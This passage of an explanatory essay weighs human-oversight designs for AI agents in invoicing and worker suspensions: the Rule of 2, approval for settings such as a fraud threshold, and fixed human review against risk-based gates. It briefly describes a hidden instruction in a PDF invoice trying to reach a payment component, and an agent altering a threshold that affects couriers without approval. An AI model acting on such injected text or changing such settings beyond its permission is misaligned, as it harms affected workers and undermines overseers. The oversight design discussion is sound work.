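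The last entry applies the Rule of 2. One component reads the invoice and passes on only fixed fields, such as the amount, date and invoice number. This prevents a hidden instruction in the PDF from reaching the component that pays, but a false amount can still get through, so the comparison with the original order is still necessary.

The five-day delay lets the sole trader with the reused invoice number explain the mistake before the rejection takes effect. No law outside Article 22 gives him this chance, but the company might still want to offer it because it costs less than arguing over an unpaid bill.

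The edit to the fraud threshold is harder to catch. The design requires approval for any setting that affects people's accounts, but an engineer may have named this one "limit_2" years ago, and the software would then have no basis for stopping the agent. Nannini and colleagues regard a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's basic task. With that inventory, the company would know that "limit_2" determines who loses work. Until the inventory is complete, it would be safer to require approval for every setting not listed as harmless.

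The approver also needs to see the consequences of a change. A request to "simplify limit_2 from 80 to 70" looks like tidying up unless it includes the number of couriers the change would have caught last month.

### Should every suspension need a human?

Platforms must follow the human decision rule, which is a legal minimum. It is still open whether warehouses, call centres and other employers must follow it too, though the Quality Jobs Act may settle this.

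Supporters of risk-based gates can argue that a fixed rule wastes reviewers' time. Suppose an employer's agent recommends 400 suspensions a month, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers have 200 hours. If they spend half an hour on each case and catch 60% of the errors, they prevent 24 wrongful suspensions. Now suppose the agent can separate 200 clear cases from 200 doubtful ones, and 36 of the 40 errors are among the doubtful ones. Reviewers skip the clear cases and spend an hour on each doubtful one. If the extra time lets them catch 75% of the errors in the doubtful cases, they prevent 27 wrongful suspensions in the same 200 hours.

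The advantage depends on how well the agent sorts the cases. The gates spare more people than the fixed rule only if fewer than eight of the 40 errors are among the "clear" cases. If ten are, reviewers see only 30 errors and catch about 22, fewer than under the fixed rule. An employer that never examined the clear cases would not discover these errors. The agent's confidence is also most likely to be wrong when there is a fault it can't detect, such as a bad GPS feed.

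The gates look better when they free time for decisions that a fixed rule leaves out. An employer might spend some of those 200 hours reviewing lasting pay cuts or the cases of people whose shifts have disappeared without notice. Whether this is better depends on how much those people could lose. Correcting fifty refused payments of €9 saves €450, less than half of what one wrongful suspension cost Daria.

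The case for an unconditional rule rests on more than the number of errors. The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl identifies several purposes behind Article 22, among them protecting people's ability to influence decisions about them and preventing decision-makers from abdicating responsibility. A courier in the "clear" group loses both protections, because nobody has listened to her and nobody at the company has had to decide that she should lose her income. Even if a gate spares three more people overall, she can fairly object that the company chose not to look at her case because software classed it as clear.

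Requiring a human decision on each suspension also limits how fast a mistake can spread. If a faulty update makes an agent recommend 5,000 suspensions overnight, reviewing them at half an hour each would take 2,500 hours, and someone would notice the backlog long before the reviews were finished. With a risk-based gate, the same update might mark all 5,000 cases as clear enough to skip review, and the employer would find out only when workers reported the next morning that they couldn't log in.

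A fixed rule is also easier to enforce. An inspector can ask who made a decision and what material that person opened. To enforce a risk-based rule, the inspector would first have to show that the employer had assigned the decision the wrong risk level.

The strongest objection to the fixed rule is that employers will comply on paper and give reviewers two minutes for each case. Any rule that depends on human approval has this problem, including gates, but gates leave fewer cases to approve and so more time for each. An employer can get much of that benefit without giving up the human decision by spending more time on doubtful cases. In the example above, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each clear case and fifty on each doubtful one, which also takes 200 hours. Ten minutes is enough to open the original evidence and, in many cases, make one phone call.
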